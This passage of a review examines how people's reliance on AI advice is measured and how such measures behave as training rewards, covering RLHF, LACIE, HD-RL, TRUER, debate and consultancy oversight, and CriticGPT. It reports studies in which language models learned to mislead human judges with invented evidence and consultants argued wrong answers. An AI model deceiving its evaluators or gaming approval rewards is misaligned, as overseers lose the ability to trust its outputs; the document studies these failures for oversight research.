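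Agreement and switch rates measure how much people rely on the AI, regardless of whether they should. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the agreement rate in particular, since someone can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. In its four medical studies, covering 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI reached 81%, while the AI's effect on decision quality varied considerably.

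Schoeffer and colleagues explain more generally why neither the amount of reliance nor accuracy is a sufficient measure on its own. Accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice, as in the used-car experiment, and people can follow too much or too little advice and still be more accurate than the AI.

Two people each decide the same ten cases with advice from an AI that gets seven right. The first overrides the advice four times, catching all three errors and rejecting one right answer. The second overrides it twice, catching two errors and missing the third. Both make nine correct decisions. The first person followed the advice six times and the second eight times, so by this count the first under-relied on an AI that was right seven times and the second over-relied. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference in behaviour, and follow rates alone don't show that both people made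 two more correct decisions than the AI.

### Using the measures as rewards

A measure can describe people's behaviour well and still be a bad reward for training an explainer. The simplest check is whether an explainer could score well by making people behave the same way on every case. The next table gives the scores of three people who never judge the advice on its merits and whose first answers match those in the invented example.

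| Measure | Person in the example | Always follows the advice | Always keeps the first answer | Always rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 89% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Switch rate | 56% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate (lower is better) | 65% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Under-reliance rate (lower is better) | 8% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | 64% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
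| Relative AI reliance | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the two relative measures | 66% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 90% | 75% | 10% |

Rewarding a low over-reliance rate encourages blanket distrust, because the person who rejects everything scores a perfect 0% while getting only 10% of cases right. Relative self-reliance has the same problem, while relative AI reliance gives the maximum score to blind agreement. A reward that used any of the three would also need to include its counterpart. Of the 22 papers, 13 reported an over-reliance rate and only 8 an under-reliance rate, so a developer who adopted the more commonly reported measure alone would reward blanket distrust.

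Accuracy on initial disagreements rewards agreeing with the AI, not distrusting it. The AI is right in 200 of the 250 disagreements, so someone who always defers to it scores 80% and beats the person who tries to tell when it is wrong. Team accuracy has the same problem, but there the odds that the AI is right are nine to one instead of four to one.

The average of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance treats all three indiscriminate people alike. In a two-option task it equals

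½ + ½ × (share of right advice adopted − share of wrong advice adopted),

where both shares cover only initial disagreements. This has the same form as the balanced score. It gives each of the 50 AI-wrong cases four times the weight of each of the 200 AI-right cases, because four to one are the odds that the AI is right when it contradicts this person. Like the balanced score, it can still rise when an explainer only shifts people's general level of trust.

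More seriously, this average ignores three quarters of the cases. Suppose a better explanation exposes 25 of the 50 errors that the person and the AI share. Team accuracy rises from 86% to 88.5%, and b rises from 35% to 60%. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not change, so the explainer gets no reward for the improvement. Help arguably matters most on these shared errors, because the person did not already suspect the AI was wrong.

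The omission also means that an explainer trained only on the relative measures could cast doubt on confirmed answers without penalty. If its explanations led the person to abandon 100 of the 700 right answers that the AI had confirmed, team accuracy would fall by ten points, but neither relative measure would change. Measures that cover every case, such as a and b, would penalise this.

Campagner and colleagues include these cases among eight possible patterns, defined by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right. When the first answer and the advice are both wrong and the person then corrects the error, they call it "beneficial under-reliance". When both are right and the person then abandons the right answer, they call it "detrimental under-reliance". A reward that gave sensible values to all eight patterns would remove the gap.

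With more than two options, the person and the AI can be wrong in different ways. For example, a doctor might suspect one disease and the AI another when the patient has a third. Relative AI reliance counts only cases where the AI is right, and relative self-reliance counts only cases where the person's first answer is right, so neither covers this case. Accuracy on initial disagreements includes it, and counts the doctor as correct only if the final diagnosis is the third disease.

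Small denominators also make the estimates imprecise. At p = 0.9, relative self-reliance in the example is calculated from 50 of the 1,000 cases. If those cases are independent, the 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. At p = 0.99, with the person still right on half the AI's errors, only five cases in a thousand would count. Even fewer would count if the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people. Campagner and colleagues object to such conditional rates partly because using fewer cases usually makes the estimate less certain.

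The problem is worse for individuals. If each of 16 cases has a 5% chance that the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, 44% of participants will see no such case, and their relative self-reliance will be undefined. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by making the AI wrong on half the reviews. A developer who does the same gets more precise estimates, but they describe how people respond to an AI that fails far more often than the real one.

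### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

All the measures so far judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. But a sensible person who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right will still be wrong one time in twenty, and the over-reliance rate counts that as a fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right and picks the more likely one.

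Suppose the invented cases are scans, some clear and some blurred. On clear scans, the person and the AI disagree 200 times, and the AI is right in 190 of them. On blurred scans they disagree 50 times, and the AI is right in only 10. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on the clear scans and the person on the blurred ones, getting 230 of the 250 disagreements right. The person and the AI are both right in another 700 cases, which brings the total to 930 correct decisions. Always following the AI gives 900, so combining the two sources adds at most 30 correct decisions.

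The person in the example gets 860 right, 70 fewer than the rational decision-maker. Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into two parts. The person adopted the AI's answer in 140 of the 250 disagreements, so the method calculates the best result possible with exactly 140 adoptions. That result comes from adopting the AI's answer only on clear scans, which gives 133 right answers. The person's own answers add 3 on the other 60 clear scans and 40 on the 50 blurred ones. Including the 700 shared right answers, the total is 876.

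Reliance loss is the gap between 930 and 876, or 54 decisions. The person lost these by following the AI too seldom. Discrimination loss is the gap between 876 and 860, or 16 decisions, which the person lost by following the AI in the wrong places. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the 30 decisions that good combination is worth, so that results from different experiments share a scale.)

The split can overturn the usual diagnosis. Most of the loss for the person in the example comes from scepticism, but a designer looking only at outcomes would see that they follow 65% of the wrong advice and might try to make them more sceptical. Ranking people by how far they fall short of the rational decision-maker, which decision theorists call regret, can also give a different order from ranking them by over-reliance rate. Someone who always follows the AI has an over-reliance rate of 100% but falls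 only 30 decisions short, while the person in the example has a lower over-reliance rate and falls 70 short.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering their general trust in the AI would therefore have barely improved their performance.

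In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. No explanation could therefore have improved much on the AI alone. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a coloured map of the important words, but reliance loss was similar.

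The measured size of the discrimination loss depends on how well researchers estimate the rational decision-maker's score. When every case is a different piece of text, each appears too rarely to show how often the AI would be right on similar cases. The main analyses assume the rational decision-maker knows the recorded outcomes, which makes its score too high and can make people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues repeated the analyses with similar cases grouped together, which errs in the other direction, and report that their conclusions held.

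The total loss is flawed as a training reward. Under Guo and colleagues' assumptions, a rational decision-maker already knows everything an explanation of the AI's advice could convey, so the benchmark stays fixed whatever the explainer writes, and the only way to reduce the loss is to raise the person's average payoff. If every correct decision has the same payoff, this means raising team accuracy, with the same nine-to-one trade-off. Putting an error weight into the payoff gives the weighted reward again.

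Rewarding only one part of the loss would be worse. A person who always or never follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because each of those rates can be reached in only one way. Someone who adopts the AI's answer in a random 80% of disagreements has no reliance loss, since 80% is the rational rate in the example. The split is useful for diagnosing problems, but neither part gives an explainer a reason to locate the AI's errors.

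### What asking for a first answer changes

The answer-twice procedure may change the behaviour it measures. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, which they suggest could explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. They also cite earlier evidence that answering first can reduce over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis gives some support to this. In a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants judged whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment along with the question, and others answered before seeing it and then revised. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Compared with the rational decision-maker, the people who answered first had less reliance loss and slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have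 brought their overall level of trust closer to what it should have been, without making them better at telling which advice to trust.

For this reason among others, Schoeffer and colleagues study people who see the task and the advice together. They add that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. A loan officer who opens a file with the AI's recommendation at the top, for example, has no earlier opinion to defend. An explainer trained on people who had already given their own answer would learn to persuade or warn a different kind of reader.

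To get round this, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer with a model trained on decisions that people made without AI help, though they note that this too is only an approximation. If the model predicts that someone has a 60% chance of being right alone, we still don't know whether they would have been right on this occasion, so a reward based on the prediction can credit the explainer for changes it didn't cause.

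If a second model stands in for the person, getting its first answer takes only an extra run without the advice. But models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. If a model changed 10% of its answers between runs of a two-option task without any advice, it would score 10% on relative AI reliance and 90% on relative self-reliance. A developer would need to measure that background rate, by asking the model twice without advice, before attributing any switch to the explainer.

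## Experiments that train the AI on the decisions it leads to

A model in training will exploit whatever the measure leaves out. Several teams have trained AI systems on people's decisions or on a simulation of them. One of the simplest systems gave no explanations. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to maximise the joint payoff of the classifier and an imagined user.

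### Classifiers with an imagined user

Each classifier recommended one of two labels and stated its confidence, the probability that the label was right. The user either accepted the recommendation or ignored it and solved the case alone. A correct decision earned 1 point, a mistake cost β points, and solving the case cost a further λ points of effort. Bansal and colleagues assumed a rational user who takes the confidence at face value and is right with probability s when working alone. That user accepts whenever

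confidence ≥ s − λ/(1 + β).

The main experiments set s = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The user therefore made no mistakes on the cases they solved, lost half a point for each one, and accepted any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. Below that level the classifier's accuracy didn't affect the payoff, because the user solved those cases anyway. Ordinary training treats all cases alike, whereas training on the payoff lets a classifier give up accuracy on cases the user will solve and make more recommendations that the user can safely accept.

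The researchers ran both kinds of training on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, with two types of model. The expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For a linear model predicting deaths in hospital, it rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On one synthetic dataset, it rose from 0.524 to 0.626, while accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

Those figures are calculated from the classifier's own probabilities. When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions instead, the payoff fell in all eight comparisons on real data. They attribute this to a known mismatch between training losses and evaluation metrics. Part of the mismatch comes from the formula, which is linear in the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and so favours overstated confidence. Suppose a label is right 80% of the time. Under the formula, reporting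 80% scores 0.36 on average and reporting 100% scores 0.60. The user accepts the label in both cases, so the team's actual average payoff is 0.60 either way. Any decision reward that relies on a simulated person who believes whatever probability the model reports has this weakness.

On one credit-risk dataset, the linear model's accuracy fell from 73% to 48%, and its predictions became uncertain in every case. The user then solved every case, and the team earned 0.500, the same as the user earns alone but still more than the accurate classifier's 0.487.

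Bansal and colleagues also looked at reweighting, which counts some inputs more than others in training. The weights would depend on the output of the classifier being trained, and an iterative version tended to oscillate in their initial analysis. An error weight has the same problem if the adviser is still learning, because the set of cases it gets wrong keeps changing. The study involved no human subjects, and its payoff has no error weight because the same penalty β applies to accepting a wrong label and to solving a case wrongly.

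### Training on approval

Real people judged the outputs in the next experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains on the predictions. If people can only accept or reject the AI's answer, the reward is in effect

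approval = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

Approval differs from team accuracy only in the last term, where it gives a small reward for missing errors and team accuracy gives the same reward for catching them.

Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They tried two rewards for the first model, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The second model's reward was 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

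The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
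| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves barely became more accurate. The last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the result. With the first reward, b fell from 59% to 35%.

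People judging programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its arguments were more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

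When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead of human approval, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The approval reward therefore caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. This is weaker evidence against rewarding team accuracy, which would have penalised every wrong approval, but it shows that small models can learn to persuade people of wrong answers without being instructed to mislead.

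### A speaker and a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, put the correctness of the answer back into the reward. Their method trains a model to sound confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. It works in six steps:

1. A language model, the speaker, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, with instructions to express its confidence.
2. A program checks each answer against the correct one.
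3. The program blanks out the answer itself and leaves the surrounding wording. Without this step, the listener tended to judge answers by its own knowledge.
4. A second language model, the listener, reads what remains and gives a probability of accepting it. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
5. The method compares answers to the same question in pairs and marks the better one, which produces about 14,000 pairs.
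6. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. This technique is called direct preference optimisation.

The preferences follow a fixed order. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects tie for best. A right answer that the listener rejects ranks below them, and a wrong answer that the listener accepts ranks last. The order therefore treats following wrong advice as worse than rejecting right advice, whereas equal weights would make the two tie. But the order doesn't specify how much worse, so making it three times or thirty times as bad to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one would produce the same pairs and the same training.

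An ordinary error weight would have encouraged the speaker to give wrong answers and cast doubt on them, because the speaker writes the advice as well as the commentary. At w = 9, a wrong answer that the listener rejects would earn 9, while a right answer that the listener accepts would earn 1. The LACIE order removes that incentive by ranking these two outcomes equally, although a wrong answer expressed with doubt still ranks above a right answer expressed with doubt. An explainer that comments on another model's fixed advice can't exploit the weight this way, because it can't make the advice wrong.

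For the human test, annotators accepted or rejected the model's answers, from before and after training, to 100 trivia questions. The instructions presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions that the annotators could answer themselves.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
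| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

The number of wrong answers people accepted fell by 47%, from 32 to 17, and the share they rejected (b) rose from 24% to 59%. The share of right answers they accepted (a) fell only slightly, from 84% to 81%. It would have fallen more if people had simply become more suspicious, so they did get better at telling right answers from wrong. However, the study had only five annotators, and rejecting a wrong trivia answer doesn't supply the right one.

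The simulated listener showed the same improvement. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 54% to 74%. Training on correctness alone, without the listener, reached only 58%.

Some of the gain probably came from the model declining to answer. On 1,000 test questions, the share without a usable answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although the training data contained no abstentions. The abstentions were sensible, because the untrained model had been much less accurate on those questions. Abstaining keeps readers from accepting a wrong answer, but a hospital that pays for advice may not want to go without it in a quarter of its cases. On a separate set of questions about popular misconceptions, a truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 while an informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Confident answers could also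 be rude. The trained model gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it correctly named the month of the attack.

The usual bias towards agreement barely existed in this experiment. The model was right on about 47% of the questions in the human test, so the neutral error weight was about 0.9 and unweighted accuracy was already close to balanced. The experiment can't show whether a similar order would overcome a nine-to-one imbalance.

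### Training on a model of human decisions

Shu and colleagues, whose hints helped readers tell AI-written from human-written texts, trained their explainer on predictions of what people would decide. Their method, HD-RL, needs three separate sets of texts so that no stage benefits from having seen the answers. They took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model rewrite each one from a summary. They used 60% of the texts to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test, keeping each post and its rewrite in the same set.

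For the first set, three commercial models wrote the explanations as short lists of hints in the form "Look for ...". Shu and colleagues left out the verdict because readers tend to anchor on it. The readers' decisions were 51.3% correct, barely better than guessing. Readers leaned markedly toward judging texts human-written, and were right on 61.2% of the human-written texts and 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

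The simulator that predicts these decisions consists of five small neural networks, which take as input a larger language model's (Qwen 3.6) internal representation of the text and its hints. On texts outside its training data, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Always guessing the majority response to each pair of text and hints would reach 72.9% on the collected data. Without the hints, the simulator's accuracy was 60.8%. The simulator needs to use the hints because training compares several explanations of the same text, and a simulator that used only the text would give them all the same score.

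If q is the predicted probability that a reader of the explanation decides correctly, the reward is

reward = 1 + ln(q), but never below −5.

An explanation earns 0.31 if half its readers decide correctly, 0.89 if 90% do, and −1.30 if 90% decide incorrectly. The training objective also discourages long explanations and large departures from the original model.

In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 judgements, and each person saw hints from only one of four explainers. The table shows the raw accuracy on each kind of text and an overall estimate that adjusts for differences between readers and texts.

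| What the explainer trained on | Human-written texts | AI-written texts | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 68.0% | 63.0% | 63.7% |
| Decisions by a language model posing as a reader | 61.2% | 49.1% | 55.1% |
| The explainer's own verdicts | 59.0% | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 57.7% | 45.7% | 51.0% |

Comparison with the second row suggests that simulated recipients can be misleading. The language model posing as a reader judged 76.4% of the original texts correctly, while people given the same kind of hints judged 51.3% correctly. The model could presumably recognise AI writing already, so its decisions were little evidence of which hints help someone who can't. The human test had no group without hints, so it shows that HD-RL produced better hints than the alternatives but not how much any of them helped.

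HD-RL corrects an imbalance between the true classes, human-written and AI-written texts. The other three explainers left readers wrong on more than half of the AI-written texts. The AI judge contributed to this problem by choosing a hint that pointed to human authorship 83.6% of the time even when a text was AI-written. In the original data, readers of AI-written texts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to AI features and 37.3% when they pointed to human ones.

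Even when the classes are balanced, the advice can be right far more often than it is wrong. Suppose an adviser judges 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written, and is right on 90% of each half. It is then right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. An explainer that gets readers to agree with the adviser every time scores 90% on both classes.

HD-RL gave readers no explicit advice, but its hints often implied some. Shu and colleagues give the example of a post whose writer is "pumped" but "nervous" about a new job. A hint about neatly balanced emotional contrasts suggests an AI wrote it, and a hint about informal emotive language suggests a person did. A reader who notices this is in effect following the explainer's opinion. The study doesn't report readers' accuracy separately for the cases where the hints implied the wrong answer, which are the ones that matter for error detection. The explainer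 trained on its own verdicts was right on 85.7% of test texts, far more than its readers, so telling readers its verdict would probably have raised their accuracy more than any hints did.

ComplLLM, a 2026 method from Ziyang Guo and colleagues, trains a language model to extract signals that complement an existing recommendation, according to Shu and colleagues, who cite it as a precedent for their own work. Under such an objective, repeating the recommendation earns no reward. But at equal payoffs, the flaw warning with a 10% false-alarm rate would also earn no reward if the reader had no other information. Rewarding complementary information therefore removes the reward for agreement without giving errors more weight.

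### How an error weight can vanish in training

With the algorithm Shu and colleagues used, multiplying the reward by w on cases where the AI is wrong would have no effect, although it is the natural way to make HD-RL emphasise those cases.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works on one prompt at a time. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in HD-RL, and the algorithm compares their rewards. From each reward r it subtracts the group's mean μ, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ. The outcome, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. When an explainer comments on fixed advice, all eight explanations concern the same case, so all eight rewards carry the same weight. The mean and standard deviation carry it too, and it cancels:

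(w·r − w·μ) / (w·σ) = (r − μ) / σ.

For example, suppose six of the eight explanations lead to a correct decision and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. With w = 9, the rewards are 9 and 0, the mean is 6.75 and the standard deviation is 3.90, but the advantages are the same. Setting w to 900 would not change the training either.

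The same step removes most of the extra weight that HD-RL's logarithm would give to cases readers mostly get wrong. Raising a reader's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, about six times the 0.12 added by raising it from 80% to 90%. But each text forms its own group, and dividing by the group's spread brings both kinds of text back to the same scale. The logarithm still affects the comparison within a group, where it penalizes the worst explanations more heavily. Shu and colleagues leave a comparison with plain predicted accuracy to future work.

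The weight still has an effect if it differs within a group, as it does when the model writes its own advice and gets some answers to a prompt right and others wrong. It also has an effect if the developer multiplies the advantage instead of the reward. In the example, a weight of 9 would turn +0.58 and −1.73 into +5.2 and −15.6. Drawing AI-wrong cases more often also works, since each extra draw forms a new group that contributes separately to the update.

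None of these repairs helps if the recipient follows the wrong advice after all eight explanations. Every reward in the group is then the same, so every advantage is zero, and multiplying by a weight of nine leaves it at zero. An explainer that has never produced a convincing criticism of wrong advice can't learn to produce one from the weight alone.

### Weights for wrong majorities and right minorities

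Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, apply their weights after the standardising step. Their experiments involve no people, but the problem is similar. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model without access to correct answers writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training rewards the solutions that give the most common answer. If 18 of the 32 share a wrong answer and 10 have the right one, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.88 and the right one −1.13, so the model becomes more likely to repeat its mistake.

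To counter this, Shen and colleagues train a second model, the rectifier, to judge solutions on a small set of problems with known answers. The rectifier reads a problem and one solution and gives a score s from 0 to 9. Its reward is 1 − 2(s/9 − c)², where c is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is slightly lower if the score contradicts the rectifier's stated reason. The researchers then freeze the rectifier and use it to check the most common answer on new problems. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, the model being trained gets no reward signal from that problem.

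The weights emphasise solutions for which popularity is misleading. For one rectifier they came to this:

| Solution | Number | Weight on each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, right | 1,621 | 0.28 | 12.5% |
| Most common answer, wrong | 440 | 3.11 | 37.5% |
| Less common answer, right | 153 | 8.94 | 37.5% |
| Less common answer, wrong | 1,434 | 0.32 | 12.5% |

A wrong majority answer counts 11 times as much as a right one, although a weight of 3.7 would balance the two. This alone would reward rejecting popular answers, but the weights for less common answers favour acceptance by the same amount. Right and wrong solutions therefore each carry half of the total weight, so accepting or rejecting everything gains nothing. The rectifier's input also doesn't show which answer was the most common. An explainer for people can't use this protection, because a human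 recipient can see the AI's advice.

TRUER produced a more accurate model than plain majority-vote training in all nine configurations, but the gains varied widely. On 370 problems from a standard mathematics set, a small model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.5%, close to the 70.9% of a model trained on the true answers. On 40 competition problems, a different model's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 60.2%, while training on the true answers gave 88.2%. Most configurations used a single training run. The one that the team repeated three times improved each time, by 4.6 points on average.

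Over the same 92,160 solutions, the rectifier cut the number of wrong solutions that earned a reward from 4,012 to 1,081, but raised the number of right solutions that earned none from 1,088 to 2,284. This was a net improvement, since total reward errors fell by a third, but part of it came from a stricter reward that rejected more answers, both right and wrong.

Shen and colleagues never trained the same rectifier with equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weights contributed. They did compare trained and untrained rectifiers, and training helped more in some comparisons than in others. On the competition problems with one model, accuracy was 56.1% with majority voting, 59.2% with an untrained rectifier and 59.4% with the trained one. On a harder competition set, accuracy was 20.2% with majority voting, 19.0% with a smaller untrained rectifier and 21.5% with the trained version. The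 compared runs also differed in hardware or software settings.

### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that trains the same explainer twice, once on raw human decisions and once with extra weight on cases where the AI is wrong. The closest experiments each change something else. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared listener-aware training with training on correctness alone, and Shu and colleagues compared four sources of reward. Of these, only TRUER puts an explicit numerical weight on misleading cases, and it uses another model as the judge.

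The settings would also make it hard to see a difference between weighted and raw accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned ways of displaying advice, the AI was about 80% accurate, and a supplementary test shifted its signal to lower this to about 70% and 60%. After retraining at each level, their method stayed competitive with the best fixed displays, and at 60% it consulted people heavily when doing so carried no penalty. At those accuracies the neutral weight is only 1.5 to 4, so raw accuracy is already fairly close to balanced. The imbalance is far larger when advice is right 99% of the time, but none of these experiments trained an explainer for people on such advice.

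## Training and testing with right and wrong cases in equal number

When the AI is usually right, errors are scarce, and giving them more weight doesn't add new ones. Researchers can instead create wrong cases until they are as common as right ones, so that plain team accuracy equals the balanced score. Some tell a model to argue for a wrong answer, some pay people to insert errors into good work, and some train a model to write wrong solutions that look right.

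### Advocates with assigned answers

In a debate, two advocates defend opposite answers to a question in front of a judge, who plays the role of the recipient. In a consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, defends one answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the right answer on half the questions and the wrong answer on the other half.

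In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy, using human advocates, most of them student debaters. The questions were about long science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and the advocates could show them only short quotations. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, so if the judge gave one answer 80%, its debater scored −0.32 and the other scored −2.32. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers found no difference between the procedures when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates.

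The equal split stops a judge from scoring well by believing every consultant. It does not give the consultant any reason to expose an error, because the consultant's job is to win agreement whichever answer they hold. In a debate, one advocate gains by exposing the error on every question. A balanced consultancy is therefore mainly a test, while a debate can also supply a training reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an example of the second use. Its comparisons include a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one-sided arguments for both answers. The difference in judge accuracy between double consultancy and debate measures what rebuttal adds.

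Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models instead of people and ran nine tasks of 128 questions each. The consultant argued for each answer once on every question. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all the tasks. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

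They then asked what happens when the AI picks its own side, using the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. The consultant now argued for the right answer on 88% of the reading questions. Judges who heard only the consultant did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent did slightly worse when the consultant was right and much better when it was wrong. On the reading questions, overall accuracy was still higher with the consultant alone, so a team-accuracy reward would have favoured the procedure in which judges caught fewer of the AI's errors.

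*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a later experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies in which the AI was wrong half the time.

### The agent score difference

How well a consultancy appears to work depends on how often the consultant argues for the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's experiment, a Claude model chose which answers to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems. It argued for the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been more than 90% accurate.

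They propose measuring what an agent earns for arguing the truth minus what it earns for arguing the falsehood. Let T be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and F the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that instead. Then

agent score difference = log T − log F.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability T = 0.8 and a lying one with probability F = 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. T and F come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the difference is zero and lying is rewarded as much as honesty.

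Judge accuracy alone is misleading in the same example. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.6, the judge gives the right answer an average probability of 80% if the consultant is always truthful, 76% if it lies one time in ten, and 60% if it lies half the time. The judge is equally gullible in all three cases, and the agent score difference stays at 0.29. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on, so F = 1 − T and the measure gives the same information as the judge's score.

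In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. Their formula simplifies to 2(T − F) and ranges from −2 to 2. The last column of the table shows their results scored with this formula.

| Procedure | Agent score difference | Implied T − F |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
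| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Consultancy gave the agent much less incentive to be honest than a judge who ignored the agent did. The researchers suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Debate did best, but only slightly better than giving the judge no help, and the test used 100 problems and one small judge model. The agents also lied because they were instructed to, and a trained system might mislead differently.

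T − F is the same gap that determines the balanced score, but calculated from the judge's probabilities instead of follow rates. If the consultant is wrong exactly half the time, the average probability on the right answer is ½ + ½(T − F), so T − F ranks procedures in the same order as balanced accuracy calculated from those probabilities. The logarithmic version can rank them differently because it depends on the ratio of T to F. For example, T = 0.08 and F = 0.06 also give a logarithmic value of 0.29.

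### Critics trained on inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based explainer, to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

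The same contractors then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became the critic's reward. The rankings therefore came from people who already knew where the error was. Nobody measured whether a critique led an uninformed reader to the right decision, which a decision-accuracy reward would require. The training examples were also not evenly split, since the large majority contained an inserted bug.

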